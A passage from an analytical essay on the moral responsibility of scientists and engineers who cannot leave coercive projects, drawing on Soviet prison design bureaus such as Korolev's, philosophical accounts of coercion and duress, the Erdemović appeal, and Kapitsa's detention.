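# The moral responsibility of scientists and engineers who cannot leave the system they work for

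## What does it mean to be unable to leave, and what is in dispute?

A sharashka was a secret laboratory or design office inside the Soviet prison system. Its staff were scientists and engineers whom the secret police had arrested, usually on political charges, and put to work on aircraft, engines, gunpowder and other products, most of them military. The arrangement began with a secret order of May 1930 and lasted into the 1950s. Under the order, engineers convicted of "wrecking", the Soviet term for industrial sabotage, were to work on police premises to repair the damage they had supposedly caused. Inmates remained under guard, but they escaped hard labour and lived much better than prisoners in the ordinary camps.

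The case of Sergei Korolev, later the chief designer of the Soviet space programme, shows how much better a sharashka could be than a labour camp. According to *Challenge to Apollo*, Asif Siddiqi's history of that programme, the secret police arrested Korolev in June 1938 and tortured him until he signed a confession. A court sentenced him to ten years, and by August 1939 he was digging in a gold mine at Kolyma, in the far north-east. Of the 600 prisoners in the camp when he arrived, 200 were alive when he left that December. On Stalin's orders, the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev, himself a prisoner, had meanwhile drawn up a list of useful specialists that included Korolev. In September 1940 the police moved Korolev to Central Design Bureau No. 29, a sharashka near Moscow, where he worked on the bomber that became the Tu-2, which entered service in October 1942.

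What is an engineer in that position morally responsible for? He helped build a bomber for a dictatorship that was holding him on an invented charge. He did not choose to be in the bureau, but in some sense he chose to do the calculations. Similar questions arise, less starkly, for a weapons scientist whose government will not let her emigrate, an employee whose firm would ruin him if he quit, and someone who is free to resign but expects the work to continue without her.

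### What the engineer might answer for

In *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, the philosopher Heather Douglas (2003) distinguishes causing something from being morally responsible for it, since we help cause many events for which nobody would praise or blame us. On her account, we are morally responsible at least for what we intend, and to some extent for side effects too. For side effects, she uses two categories from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. A reckless person knowingly creates an unreasonable risk, while a negligent person creates one without noticing, when they should have noticed. Someone who burns the brush off a dry field without thinking about how to contain the fire is negligent, but if they see the danger and light it anyway, they are reckless.

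All of this applies to the prison bureau too. Korolev meant the bomber to fly, and he could foresee what it would do to people underneath it. In late 1942 he moved to the bureau in Kazan, which developed rocket boosters for aircraft. Nuriev (2020), in *Labour equivalent to a feat*, a history of that bureau, records that the rocket unit exploded in flight more than once during testing. An engineer who knew of a fault and kept quiet would have been reckless towards the crew. The threat that forced him to do the work would be a weak excuse for his silence, unless it also stopped him from speaking up.

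Douglas treats moral responsibility as a matter of praise and blame. For people under pressure, it helps to separate responsibility from blameworthiness. A person is responsible, in the sense needed here, if they can properly be asked to account for what they did. Blameworthiness is the degree to which they deserve blame once they have given that account. Korolev could fairly be asked what he knew about the bomber and why he worked on it, but he might deserve no blame.

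There are two quite different ways for that to happen. A justification is a reason that makes an act permissible in the circumstances. Anyone who thinks that the Soviet Union needed bombers to stop the German invasion has a justification for the Tu-2, and it would serve a free engineer just as well as an imprisoned one. Nuriev leans this way about Kazan, where he counts the prisoners' engines and boosters as a significant contribution to victory. (His title comes from a newspaper headline of June 1945 about the city's arms factories.)

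An excuse is a reason to blame someone less, or not at all, for an act that stays wrong. In the early 1930s, for example, the Soviet secret police turned a convent in Suzdal into a prison laboratory and forced about nineteen specialists in plague and tularaemia to work on biological weapons. If that work was wrong, fear of the camps did not make it right, but it may be a good reason not to condemn the people who did it. *Challenge to Apollo* describes a clearer case, in which Langemak, the deputy director of Korolev's institute, broke under interrogation and named the engine designer Valentin Glushko as a fellow conspirator, hoping to save his own life. Glushko went to prison, and the police shot Langemak anyway. Naming an innocent colleague is wrong, but few people would blame Langemak much for it.

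Both men acted under a coercive threat, which is meant to make someone choose an act. Physical force leaves no choice. Guards cannot physically force a man to calculate the loads on a wing, so a state that wants designs from its prisoners has to rely on threats and rewards. A coerced engineer has therefore nearly always acted, and cannot say that others merely moved his body. He can plead duress, the claim that he did wrong because of a coercive threat. Courts have their own tests for when that plea succeeds.

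Complicity, the last of the basic terms, is responsibility for knowingly contributing to a wrong that others carry out. An uncomfortable example comes from *Sharashki*, an encyclopaedia entry on Leningrad's prison bureaus, which lists one that operated inside the city's detention centre in 1931–32. Its imprisoned architects, including N. E. Lansere and B. K. Roerich, worked on the Big House, the new headquarters of the secret police. They arrested and interrogated nobody, but they almost certainly knew what the building was for.

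For an engineer like Korolev, the link to other people's wrongs is looser. *From Bounded to Juxtapositional* (David-Fox, 2016) reports, from recent research on the camps, that the secret police targeted specialists whose professions they could use, such as geologists, and "recruited" them by arresting them. David-Fox also asks whether a steady supply of forced labour stimulated the demand for arrests, and leaves the question open. If it did, every successful prison bureau made arresting another engineer a little more attractive, and the inmates who did good work had a small part in that. Whether they were complicit depends on whether they knew. Most of them probably could not have known, and Korolev believed for a long time that his own arrest was a bureaucratic mistake.

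### Four situations

In this report, a person is trapped if they cannot leave a project, or can leave only by facing serious consequences that others impose. This definition covers several situations, which people often confuse with one it excludes.

Confinement is the simplest way of being unable to leave. Guards and a fence keep the person in, as at Bureau No. 29, and the only choice left is how to behave inside.

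A scientist who is banned from leaving lives more comfortably than a prisoner but may be held just as firmly. Nikolaus Riehl, a German chemist, went to the Soviet Union in 1945 to run the production of uranium for reactors. He later became scientific director of a laboratory in the Urals where Soviet prisoners and German scientists worked together. He had rank, professional colleagues and interesting problems, but no right to go home. He had to ask to return and bargain over it, and the authorities held him in quarantine near the Black Sea for about three years before letting him leave in 1955.

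In costly exit, the law lets the person go, but someone will punish them for leaving, for example by prosecuting them over secrets, keeping them out of the profession, or taking away the flat that came with the job. The words "that others impose" matter in the definition because most people who change jobs lose something, and a smaller salary elsewhere does not by itself make anyone unable to leave.

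The boundaries between these three are not sharp, and a person's legal status is a poor guide to which of them applies. Leonid Kerber, an aircraft equipment designer, received an eight-year sentence in 1938 and passed through a northern camp before reaching Bureau No. 29. According to the Iofe Center's short biography, *Kerber Leonid Lvovich*, the police released him on 5 May 1941 and he continued at the same bureau as a civilian employee. He was then legally free, but whether he was banned from leaving, able to leave only with serious consequences, or an ordinary employee depends on what would have happened if he had tried to work somewhere else.

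Historians of the period distrust the official categories for much the same reason. David-Fox cites Oleg Khlevniuk's estimate that tens of millions of Soviet people were "half-free", living somewhere between the camps and normal life, and observes that it is hard to call any labour under Stalin truly free of compulsion. Nuriev describes how even the free staff at Kazan signed an undertaking to speak with the prisoners only about production, and were forbidden to ask their surnames. The free staff were also junior to the prisoners, who held the senior design posts.

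The remaining situation is different because an engineer can leave without being punished. Her leaving would not stop the project, since a competent replacement would soon take over. She may feel stuck, and people in her position often talk as if they were, but she is free to resign. Resigning would end her own contribution, which is all that is in her power. She therefore cannot say that she was forced to take part. At most, she can say that the project would have gone ahead without her, which does not show that anyone put pressure on her.

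A person can also be both confined and replaceable. Nuriev writes that when the Kazan bureau was being set up, officials searched the whole camp system for specialists with the right training. Many of the bureau's inmates were replaceable as well as confined, so they could in principle have offered both defences. It matters which defence someone offers, because either can fail while the other holds. A further complication is collective unfreedom, in which each member of a group could leave but the group as a whole could not.

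### What the usual accounts take for granted

Most writing on the ethics of science concerns people who are free to act on their conclusions. Douglas is unusually explicit about this assumption. She notes that coercion is a standard topic in the general philosophy of responsibility, but that the responsibility of scientists does not depend on it, because scientists are "not usually under threat of force to not consider certain moral issues". She regards coercion, when it does occur, as a pathology, in science as anywhere else.

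She rejects the old claim that scientists, because they pursue truth, need not worry about the consequences of their work. She argues that knowledge does not outrank every other value, since if it did, we would hand over our children for biochemical experiments. She also argues that nobody outside the laboratory can consider the consequences for scientists, because many of the choices that matter concern details of method and the interpretation of data. Scientists can therefore either carry the general duty to think about harm themselves or give up their autonomy by passing that duty to overseers with a say at every stage of the research.

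Setting coercion aside is reasonable for that purpose, because a threat that excuses a plumber presumably excuses a physicist under the same conditions. But the assumption leaves out a lot.

Its wording is narrow. It covers threats against *considering* moral issues, which the secret police had little need to make. An inmate of a sharashka could consider the morality of bombers as much as he liked, but the threat applied to how he acted. The word "force" also excludes cases where people could leave without facing violence but might lose a career or a home.

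More seriously, the bargain fails in a prison bureau, where the inmates had lost their autonomy but nobody had taken over the moral thinking in return. The officers in charge at Kazan had some technical education but, in Nuriev's account, often understood little of the prisoners' work, because their job was security and the prison regime. If Douglas is right that important choices are made deep within technical practice, then a jailer who cannot follow the work cannot dictate those choices. A coerced engineer therefore still makes a fair number of decisions that no threat covers, such as how hard to push, which improvement to propose and which danger to mention. A threat may excuse him for taking on the assignment but leave him responsible for some of these decisions.

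Other guidance has the same gap. In 2005 the InterAcademy Panel, a network of science academies, declared that scientists should refuse research that has only harmful consequences for humankind. Academies from more than 60 countries endorsed the statement, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*. The instruction is clear and not very demanding for a university biologist. The plague specialists at Suzdal could also have refused, in the sense that they controlled their own movements, but a rule that leaves out what a scientist might suffer for refusing doesn't help us judge those who did not refuse. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, a paper on research that can serve both good and harmful ends, describes two obvious options for a scientist. She can assess the likely uses of her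 results and decide whether she may proceed, or she can escape the problem by changing her circumstances, for instance by developing a safeguard against misuse. Both options assume that she has some control over what she does next.

### Three questions

Once coercion is back in the picture, the disagreement comes down to three questions, and Korolev's case raises all of them.

One dispute is whether the threat excuses the work. A return to Kolyma, where two prisoners in three had died within months, is about as strong a threat as anyone could plead, and the loss of a pension is a much weaker one. People who agree on that still disagree about why. Some ask what an ordinary person could be expected to withstand. Others weigh the harm threatened against the harm done, and on that view even the fear of death may not excuse helping to kill a large number of strangers. Rewards complicate the question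 further. For the engineers at Kazan a successful design was, in Nuriev's phrase, a "ticket out", and an order for early release came in July 1944. A man working for his freedom acts from hope as well as fear, though his jailers had taken that freedom from him.

Another question is whether inner dissent matters. A person can comply with a system's demands without endorsing its aims, that is, without accepting them as their own and being willing to pursue them in the absence of a threat. *Challenge to Apollo* relays reports that Korolev never hid his contempt for the regime. It also records that he came to Kazan after repeatedly asking for a transfer to rocket engines, and in 1945 the state decorated him for his work there. He may have despised the government and loved the engineering. Siddiqi (2014), in *Stalin's scientists*, complains that Western views of Soviet science are stuck in a "simplistic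 dichotomy of good versus evil", and Korolev fits neither category. His private opinions made no difference to anyone under the bombs, but they might matter a great deal to whether he deserves blame, if blame is a response to the attitude behind an act.

The third question is whether it matters that the project would have gone ahead anyway. Had Korolev refused, the Tu-2 would very likely have flown without him, and his place at Bureau No. 29 might have gone to another prisoner who was starving in a camp. His refusal would probably have achieved nothing except his own return to the mines. But every other engineer in the bureau could have reasoned the same way, and if that reasoning excuses each of them, nobody is responsible for the bomber they built together.

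## When does a threat excuse taking part?

Aristotle opened the third book of the *Nicomachean Ethics* with a case much like the prison engineer's. A tyrant holds a man's parents and children and will kill them unless the man does something disgraceful. Aristotle compares him to a crew who throw their cargo overboard in a storm, which nobody would do for its own sake but any sensible person would do to save the people on board. In the Standard Ebooks translation of *Book III*, he calls such acts "of a mixed nature" but closer to voluntary ones, because the person wills them at the time and moves his own limbs. He reserves "compulsory" for cases where the person contributes nothing, as when a whirlwind carries him off.

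The man may still not deserve blame. Aristotle thinks we praise people who endure disgrace for a great and noble result, and blame those who endure it for a trivial one. Sometimes we pardon people because nobody could have withstood the pressure they were under. But some acts cannot be excused by any pressure, and a man should die painfully rather than do them. Aristotle finds it absurd that Alcmaeon, in a play by Euripides, claims that circumstances compelled him to kill his mother.

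This passage contains two defences. The crew have a justification, because lives were worth more than cargo, while the man who breaks under unbearable pressure has only the excuse that anyone would have broken. An engineer in a sharashka would find the justification harder to use than the crew did, because he saves himself by endangering the people his bomber may hit.

Aristotle also denies that pleasant or noble things can compel us, because everyone acts for one or the other and every act would then be compulsory. On this view, scientists cannot plead that love of their work compelled them. Korolev's love of rocketry may help explain why he worked so hard in Kazan, but it cannot be part of what forced him.

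### What makes a proposal a threat

Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion" framed the modern debate. In the simplified version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, one person coerces another when he credibly announces that he will make an action less attractive to her than not doing it, and she refrains partly for that reason. For a trapped scientist, that action is refusing to work.

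A threat proposes to make someone worse off than some baseline. Kiener's encyclopaedia entry *Coercion* explains that Nozick used two baselines, the normal course of events and the morally required one. These usually give the same answer, but Nozick describes a case where they differ. A slave owner who beats his slave every morning says one day that he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, because nobody should be beating the slave or owning him. Nozick's solution was to use the baseline that the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer the morally required one, so the proposal is a threat.

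The promise of early release at Kazan has the same structure. It was an offer compared with serving out a sentence, but an innocent man should have been free all along, and compared with that freedom it was a threat to keep him locked up unless he produced an engine.

Some critics object to letting the recipient's preferences settle the matter, but their own theories lead to the same conclusion here. Kiener reports David Zimmerman's view that an offer coerces when the person making it actively prevents the other from being better off, which is what a jailer does. According to *Coercion* (2026), a course handout on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's work, Frankfurt instead compares the proposal with what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened. If the arrest counts as part of the intervention, the intervention left the Kazan engineers worse off. So the hope of release does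 not complicate their plea of duress, because it was part of the pressure on them.

An employer's warning is harder to classify. "Do your job or I will fire you" is not normally coercive, while "sleep with me or I will fire you" is. "Work on this weapon or I will fire you" could belong with either, depending on whether the employer has any right to demand the work. On what Kiener calls moralised views, this is the right test, because only illegitimate proposals coerce. Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book adds a second condition, that the victim must be morally entitled to give in. Someone may be entitled to damage a car to avoid losing an arm, but he is not entitled to kill a person to stop his flowers being trampled.

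Wertheimer's theory gives sensible verdicts, but it may be circular. If we have to know that a scientist was entitled to give in before we can call her coerced, we cannot use the coercion to show that she was entitled to give in. Rival, non-moralised theories avoid this problem by defining coercion in terms of the pressure or power involved. According to Kiener, however, their defenders often admit that these theories cannot directly explain when coercion excuses wrongdoing, and need a further value judgement to do so.

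Both camps therefore need to judge how the threat compares with the deed. If someone threatens to break a man's windows unless he kills a stranger, the threat wrongfully interferes with him, and we could rightly call it coercion when we blame the person who made it. But it would not excuse the killing. It is better to ask separately whether someone was wrongfully threatened and whether the threat was serious enough to excuse what she did, because asking only whether she was coerced does not distinguish the two.

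### Can a threat take away responsibility?

Frankfurt's essay *Coercion and Moral Responsibility* (1988, first published in 1973) begins with a prisoner who confesses because the police have threatened to beat him. A court may throw the confession out as coerced, but Frankfurt says the prisoner's accomplices may feel, perhaps justifiably, that he should have taken the beating rather than betray them.

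*Coercion* describes how Frankfurt distinguishes duress from coercion. A man who hands over his wallet under threat because that is the most reasonable thing to do has made a choice, however unpleasant, and is responsible for it. A person is coerced only if the threat arouses a motive that he cannot control and does not want to be moved by. Frankfurt's example is someone with a pathological terror of bees, who will do anything to avoid a sting even when he knows the sting would be the lesser evil. It makes no difference whether another person creates the pressure. A traveller who avoids one fork in the road because a man on the hillside threatens to start an avalanche acts no less freely than one who avoids it because he sees that the snow is about to slide by itself.

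By Frankfurt's standard, hardly any scientist loses responsibility for years of work. Terror might make someone sign a confession under interrogation, but it is hard to see how an uncontrollable impulse could produce a wing design, which takes concentration, planning and many small decisions.

That does not settle whether the designer deserves blame. The man who gave up his wallet is responsible for handing it over, but nobody blames him for it. Frankfurt's theory explains when a choice is no longer someone's own, but most people who plead duress can admit that the choice was theirs.

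People who plead a threat as an excuse must still show that it influenced their decision to take part. In another of Frankfurt's examples, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* summarises, Jones has already decided to do something when somebody threatens him with a harsh penalty unless he does it. Jones does not care about such threats, and this one plays no part in his motivation. He is fully responsible, even though the threat was real. An engineer who would have built the missile anyway cannot use the secret police as an excuse, although it may be hard to prove what he would have done.

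### Justified, or only excused?

It matters a good deal whether duress justifies the work or only excuses it, even when the person goes free either way.

Whether Korolev's work on the Tu-2 at Bureau No. 29 was justified or only excused affects what other people could rightly have done about it. Suppose another prisoner there had wanted to stop the aircraft by altering his calculations. She would have been sabotaging something permissible if his work was justified, but preventing a wrong if it was only excused, and his excuse would have been no reason to let that wrong happen. Now suppose a free engineer, whom nobody had threatened, had offered to help him with the calculations. A justification would cover the helper too, because it concerns the act, but an excuse based on fear covers only the person who is afraid. The distinction also affects what someone owes the victims afterwards, because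 it is odd to apologise for an act that was not wrong.

The two defences call for different evidence. Justifying the work requires comparing the harm it does with the harm it avoids, while excusing it depends on how much a person can reasonably be expected to bear. The German penal code separates the two. Section 34 justifies an act that protects an interest substantially outweighing the one it damages. Under Section 35, the act remains unlawful, but the person is excused if they did it to avert an immediate danger to their own life, limb or freedom, or that of someone close to them, and had no other way to avert it.

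For most trapped scientists, an excuse is a more natural plea than a justification. They need only argue that few of us would have resisted the same threat, not that their own safety was worth more than other people's lives.

### The legal tests

Most weapons research breaks no law, so courts rarely have to decide whether duress excuses it. The legal tests for duress are still useful, because lawyers have had to spell out conditions that moral discussions often leave vague.

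The Model Penal Code is a draft criminal code that the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for the states. *Excuse*, an encyclopaedia entry on duress, quotes the central rule from section 2.09. The accused must have acted because of unlawful force, or a threat of it, against themselves or another person, and "a person of reasonable firmness in his situation" would have been unable to resist the pressure. The entry mentions a chiropractor who said he filed false medical claims because a gangster would otherwise have killed him.

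The first element, unlawful force against a person, excludes threats to property, reputation or career. A scientist whose laboratory would dismiss her and take back her flat has no defence under this section, even if the loss would ruin her. One can question this exclusion on moral grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes John Stuart Mill's remark that people might as well be in prison as unable to earn a living. But threats to property and income are much easier to make, and to invent afterwards, than threats of violence, and a defence that covered them would be available to almost everyone.

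The second element, reasonable firmness, sets a standard of ordinary courage. The drafters allowed for plain facts about the accused, such as age and health, but not for a timid temperament. The test for Korolev is therefore what a reasonably steady person of his age and health, who had already been in the Kolyma camps, could have withstood. The standard also has to take account of the deed, because the threat of a beating might make ordinary people copy a drawing but not test a poison on a prisoner.

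Section 2.09 denies the defence to anyone who recklessly put themselves in a situation where they would probably face such threats. Someone who did so negligently loses the defence only for offences for which negligence is enough for guilt. The Code does not require the threatened harm to be imminent and, unlike the traditional English rule, does not rule out the defence for murder.

The Rome Statute of 1998, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, is stricter. Under article 31(1)(d), the threat must be of imminent death, or of continuing or imminent serious bodily harm, to the accused or someone else. The accused must act necessarily and reasonably to avoid it, so someone who could safely have escaped or stalled has no defence. The accused must also not intend to cause a greater harm than the one they are trying to avoid.

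The last condition is worded in terms of intention, although it resembles a comparison of harms. An engineer who improves a bomber may foresee many deaths without intending any of them, so the condition hardly restrains her. If we read it instead as a limit on the harm she expects to cause, she might fail it badly. The article blends an excuse with a justification, and its heading, "Grounds for excluding criminal responsibility", could describe either.

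The Nuremberg Principles, which the United Nations' International Law Commission drew up in 1950, summarize the law applied at the trial of the major German war criminals. Principle IV says that orders from a government or superior do not relieve a person of responsibility, "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him". The proviso leaves duress as an exception. If a moral choice is possible whenever a person could physically have refused, then every scientist in a prison bureau had one, and the proviso protects nobody who gave in to a threat. If it means a choice that we could reasonably expect someone to make, the principle amounts to the test of reasonable firmness. The second reading makes more sense, but it gives no guidance on how much courage to expect.

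### The soldier at Branjevo

Most people accept that duress can excuse minor wrongs. The appeal of Dražen Erdemović tested how far that excuse extends. On 16 July 1995, at Branjevo farm in eastern Bosnia, members of a Bosnian Serb army unit shot roughly 1,200 unarmed Muslim men and boys captured after the fall of Srebrenica. Erdemović, a 23-year-old soldier, was one of the gunmen and thought he had killed about 70 people. He said he had refused at first, and that his commander had told him he could line up with the victims if he felt sorry for them. He pleaded guilty to a crime against humanity before the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which sentenced him to ten years.

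In October 1997 the appeal judges decided, by three votes to two, that duress cannot be a complete defence for a soldier who has killed innocent people. Judges McDonald and Vohrah, whose joint opinion gave the fullest reasons for the majority, found no settled international rule, because common-law countries generally refused the defence for murder and civil-law countries generally allowed it. They therefore relied on policy, arguing that the laws of war exist to protect people who cannot protect themselves, that soldiers should expect to risk their lives, and that a court can recognise the pressure on a man by shortening his sentence. They declined to weigh one group of lives against another.

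Antonio Cassese, one of the two dissenters, drew the opposite conclusion from the lack of a special rule on murder. International law recognised duress in general, he reasoned, so its four ordinary conditions applied to murder too. There must be an immediate threat of severe and irreparable harm, there must be no adequate way of escaping it, the crime must not be out of proportion to the threat, and the accused must not have voluntarily brought the situation on himself. Cassese accepted that killing innocent people would rarely be proportionate. But he thought it might be if the victims were certain to die whatever the accused did, because refusing would then get the accused killed without saving anyone. He believed the law should not make it a crime to fall short of martyrdom.

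The majority's best argument is the practical one that a commander who wants a massacre can always threaten his own men, and if each of them then has a complete defence, no one in the firing squad can be convicted. But mitigation is a poor substitute for an excuse when someone could not have been expected to do otherwise, because the court still convicts him and the public will take the conviction to mean that he deserved blame. Cassese's position seems fairer to the individual, although his third condition depends heavily on the claim that the victims would have died anyway, which is easy to make and hard to check.

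The appeal judges also found that Erdemović had not properly understood his plea, and sent the case back. He pleaded guilty to a war crime instead, and in March 1998 a new trial chamber accepted that he had acted under duress and sentenced him to five years in prison. The Rome Statute, adopted that July, does not exclude killing from the defence of duress, and in that respect it follows Cassese.

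A weapons scientist is usually further from the killing than Erdemović was, which counts in her favour because her work may never hurt anyone. But the threat to her is usually less immediate, and this weakens her excuse, because she has had months to look for a way out and he had minutes.

### When the threat comes from a system

Scientists often face pressure that no single person applies. Colleagues drop hints, a grant fails to arrive, and everyone knows what happened to the last person who objected. *Individual Responsibility under Systemic Corruption* (Ceva and Bagnoli, 2021) argues that pressure of this kind does not relieve public officials of responsibility.

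They begin with a more familiar threat. Mary and her infant daughter are leaving the newspaper office where Mary works when they meet a group of gunmen, who threaten to kill the child unless Mary lets them into the building. She opens the door, knowing that the gunmen will probably murder some of her colleagues.

Mary has good reasons for what she does. A threat only works on someone who can understand it and compare the alternatives, so the gunmen's success depends on her capacity to deliberate. Letting her daughter die is unthinkable to her, but Ceva and Bagnoli think this reflects what she cares about most, and so expresses her will. She is therefore responsible for opening the door, and it makes sense for her to feel guilty. But they think that blaming her would be a mistake, because every option she had involved a moral wrong, and that compassion is a better response.

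Their other character, Professor Desert, sits on a research grants committee that customarily funds friends of its chair. When she supports a more original proposal from a young researcher, colleagues call to suggest that her seat depends on backing the chair's candidate. She has devoted her whole life to her academic position, and she gives in. Ceva and Bagnoli argue that her reasoning has the same structure as Mary's, since each does what somebody else demands in order to protect what matters most to her. Professor Desert is therefore also responsible.

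Unlike Mary, she also deserves blame. The committee gave her a power for the stated purpose of rewarding good research, and she used it to protect her status. Mary's colleagues had not entrusted her with the door for any stated purpose. The blame is *pro tanto*, meaning it counts against her but other considerations could outweigh it. When refusing would bring severe personal consequences and no institution protects those who refuse, Ceva and Bagnoli allow that pity may be more fitting than blame.

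The comparison between Professor Desert and Mary is strained because it relies on the suggestion that losing her standing may be as unthinkable to Professor Desert as losing a child is to Mary. Perhaps it is, but that would reveal something unattractive about her priorities and would not make the threat any graver. The difference in what each stands to lose could explain much of why we blame Professor Desert and pity Mary, without any mention of committees. The argument about responsibility survives this objection, because both women acted for reasons and can be asked to defend them.

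The verdict of blame applies only to institutions that are legitimate or nearly just, because it rests on the mandate. An official's role gives her duties only if the institution is entitled to assign them. Even a corrupt grants committee, if it belongs to a broadly decent system, can still expect its members to reward good research. A prison bureau had no such standing, so Korolev owed the secret police no duty to do his job well, and he would have betrayed no legitimate trust by doing it badly. This argument therefore gives us no reason to blame him, but it doesn't clear him, since he still had the duty everyone has not to help kill people without good reason.

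Under this restriction, a prisoner who designs bombs for a dictator is less open to this kind of blame than a scientist at a public laboratory in a democracy who keeps quiet about a dangerous experiment to protect her promotion. The scientist has less to lose, and she has accepted a role with real authority behind it.

### Is the gunman only tempting you?

In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, an essay written after the trial of Adolf Eichmann and since republished (Arendt, 2023), Hannah Arendt argues against the idea that being tempted and being forced are almost the same. She quotes her friend Mary McCarthy, who says that if someone points a gun at you and tells you to kill your friend or die, "he is tempting you, that is all."

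On this view, the gunmen tempted Mary in the previous example. That sounds wrong partly because McCarthy's victim must kill with his own hands to save himself, while Mary opens a door to save a child. But the word "tempting" is also misleading, because a tempter usually offers something we have no claim to, whereas the gunman threatens to take away something already ours. Giving in to him does not show greed or weakness the way taking a bribe does.

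McCarthy is right that a person with a gun to his head still chooses, as Aristotle saw, so he cannot deny that the killing was his own act. But her remark does not answer someone who admits to the choice and asks not to be blamed for it. Arendt leaves room for that plea when she writes that a threat to one's life may be a legal excuse for a crime but is certainly not a moral justification. Strictly speaking, her view is compatible with Ceva and Bagnoli's treatment of Mary, since they do not claim that what she did was permissible.

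Arendt also thought that the moral problem of the Nazi years lay in how quickly friends and public figures changed their opinions early on, out of eagerness to keep up with history rather than fear. This disturbed her more than what people did under terror, because she expected fear to make cowards of most people. Duress does not excuse those who changed their opinions out of eagerness, however frightening the regime later became.

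### Threats that last for years

Philosophers' examples usually take a few minutes. A weapons programme can take a decade, and the usual conditions for duress need some adjustment.

The first problem is the requirement that the threat be imminent. Its main purpose is to ensure that the person had no other way to avoid the harm, since someone threatened with harm next month can normally go to the police. That reasoning fails when the police are making the threat. A prisoner who will be sent back to the mines whenever he refuses has no more means of escape in his third year than on his first day, and it would be perverse to deny him an excuse because the threat has no set date. The Model Penal Code is a better guide here than the Rome Statute, although the Rome Statute's reference to "continuing" harm might cover some of these cases.

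Time does weaken the plea in another way, because a threat has to explain the work at each stage. Guards may become careless, a transfer to harmless work may come up, or a new director may stop punishing people who ask to leave. Someone who was under duress when she started, but ignored a safe exit two years later, has an excuse only for those first two years. What really happened to people who refused is a historical question, and the person threatened may not have known the answer. An honest mistake about the danger should still excuse her to some extent, particularly in a state that hides what it does to dissenters.

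Whether a threat excuses someone can also depend on how she came to face it. Aristotle noted that lawmakers doubled the penalty for offences committed while drunk, because the offender could have avoided getting drunk. The Model Penal Code similarly denies the defence of duress to people who recklessly expose themselves to threats, and Cassese would have denied it to anyone who knowingly joined a group intent on committing war crimes. Korolev was not at fault in this way, because the police brought him to Bureau No. 29 and he could not have been expected to foresee it.

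Whether a threat excuses someone who joined freely depends largely on what she could have known when she joined. Suppose the army takes over a pesticide institute and forbids its staff to leave. A chemist who had joined five years earlier did nothing reckless, but a colleague who joined after the takeover for the higher pay, knowing that she could not resign, did. An intermediate case is probably more common. A physicist accepts one clearance after another, each of which makes it a little harder to leave, without ever clearly deciding to give up her freedom. She is perhaps negligent, because she should have noticed that she was losing the ability to leave.

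A court has to either allow the defence or reject it, but moral judgement can be more precise. It seems wrong to treat the reckless colleague as though nobody were threatening him now. If refusing would mean a labour camp, his fear is as real as the chemist's. It is more accurate to blame him for joining, given what he knew he was risking, and to blame him less for what he later does out of fear. He may still be more to blame overall than the chemist, because the risk he took was partly a risk to other people.

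### A worked example

In an invented case, Nadia is an engineer who works on missile guidance for a dictatorship. If she refuses to continue, there is a 50% chance that the police will send her to a camp, where one prisoner in five dies. Refusing therefore carries a 10% chance of death, or 0.1 expected deaths.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that the government will use the missile in an unjust attack that would kill 1,000 people, and that a year of Nadia's improvements to it would raise the death toll by 1%, or ten people. Her year of work then adds 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 expected deaths. The table changes one or two of these figures at a time. All the numbers are illustrative, and the last column is a judgement that does not follow from the arithmetic alone.

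| Situation | Expected deaths if she refuses | Expected deaths added by a year's work | Does fear excuse a year's work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.1 | 0.2 | Probably |
| Refusal only costs her the job | 0 | 0.2 | Hardly |
| Chance of the camp falls to 2% | 0.004 | 0.2 | Weakly |
| Chance of an attack falls to 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.01 | Yes, and she may be justified |
| Her work would raise the death toll by 50% | 0.1 | 10 | Doubtful |

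In the starting case, her work does more expected harm than it prevents, so she has no justification on these figures. She may well have an excuse, because few people would accept an even chance of being sent to a camp to prevent a fraction of one expected death among strangers. In the second and third rows, the harm is the same but the threat is weaker, so her excuse is weaker too. In the last row, the threat is as frightening as in the starting case, but she would be adding a hundred times more expected harm than she avoids, and a reasonably firm person might be expected to refuse.

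The calculation leaves out the misery of surviving a camp and any danger to her family, both of which would strengthen her case. It also counts her life and a stranger's equally. That is a fair way to test whether taking part was justified, but in judging whether it was excused, we make allowance for people who find their own death harder to accept than somebody else's.

Looking at a single year is also misleading. In the fourth row, a year's work adds 0.01 expected deaths and refusing adds 0.1, so working seems clearly the lesser harm. But obeying for a year only delays the threat by a year, and unless something changes, she will make the same comparison next January and reach the same answer. After twenty years at that rate, she will have added 0.2 expected deaths to avoid a risk of 0.1, even though every annual decision looked right when she made it. To know whether staying is justified,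 she has to estimate how long she is likely to stay. She can still have an excuse after staying stops being justified, because the camp may be just as frightening in the twentieth year as it was in the first.

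## What happened to scientists who refused?

Unlike Nadia, whose odds of ending up in a camp were given in the example, real scientists had to guess their odds, mostly from what had happened to other people who refused. Anyone who later judges a plea of duress needs the same information, which is scarce because few scientists refused and those who did often had good reason not to write down why.

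### Kapitsa's letters to Stalin

The Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitsa had worked in Cambridge for thirteen years when he visited home in September 1934 and the government refused to let him leave. Fradkin (2025), in *Возвращение П.Л. Капицы в СССР* ("The Return of P. L. Kapitsa to the USSR"), published secret police reports on him from that autumn. One informer quoted him as saying that the authorities could make him dig canals and take his body, but nobody would take his spirit. Fradkin suspects that some of what Kapitsa said and did was a performance meant to change the minds of the people deciding his case.

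If so, it failed. The state built Kapitsa an institute in Moscow and bought his Cambridge equipment for it. By 1945 he was running much of the country's oxygen production and held its highest civilian honour. That August, after Hiroshima, he joined the Special Committee in charge of the atomic bomb project. Its chairman was Lavrenti Beria, the long-serving head of the secret police, and Kapitsa was one of two scientists among its nine members.

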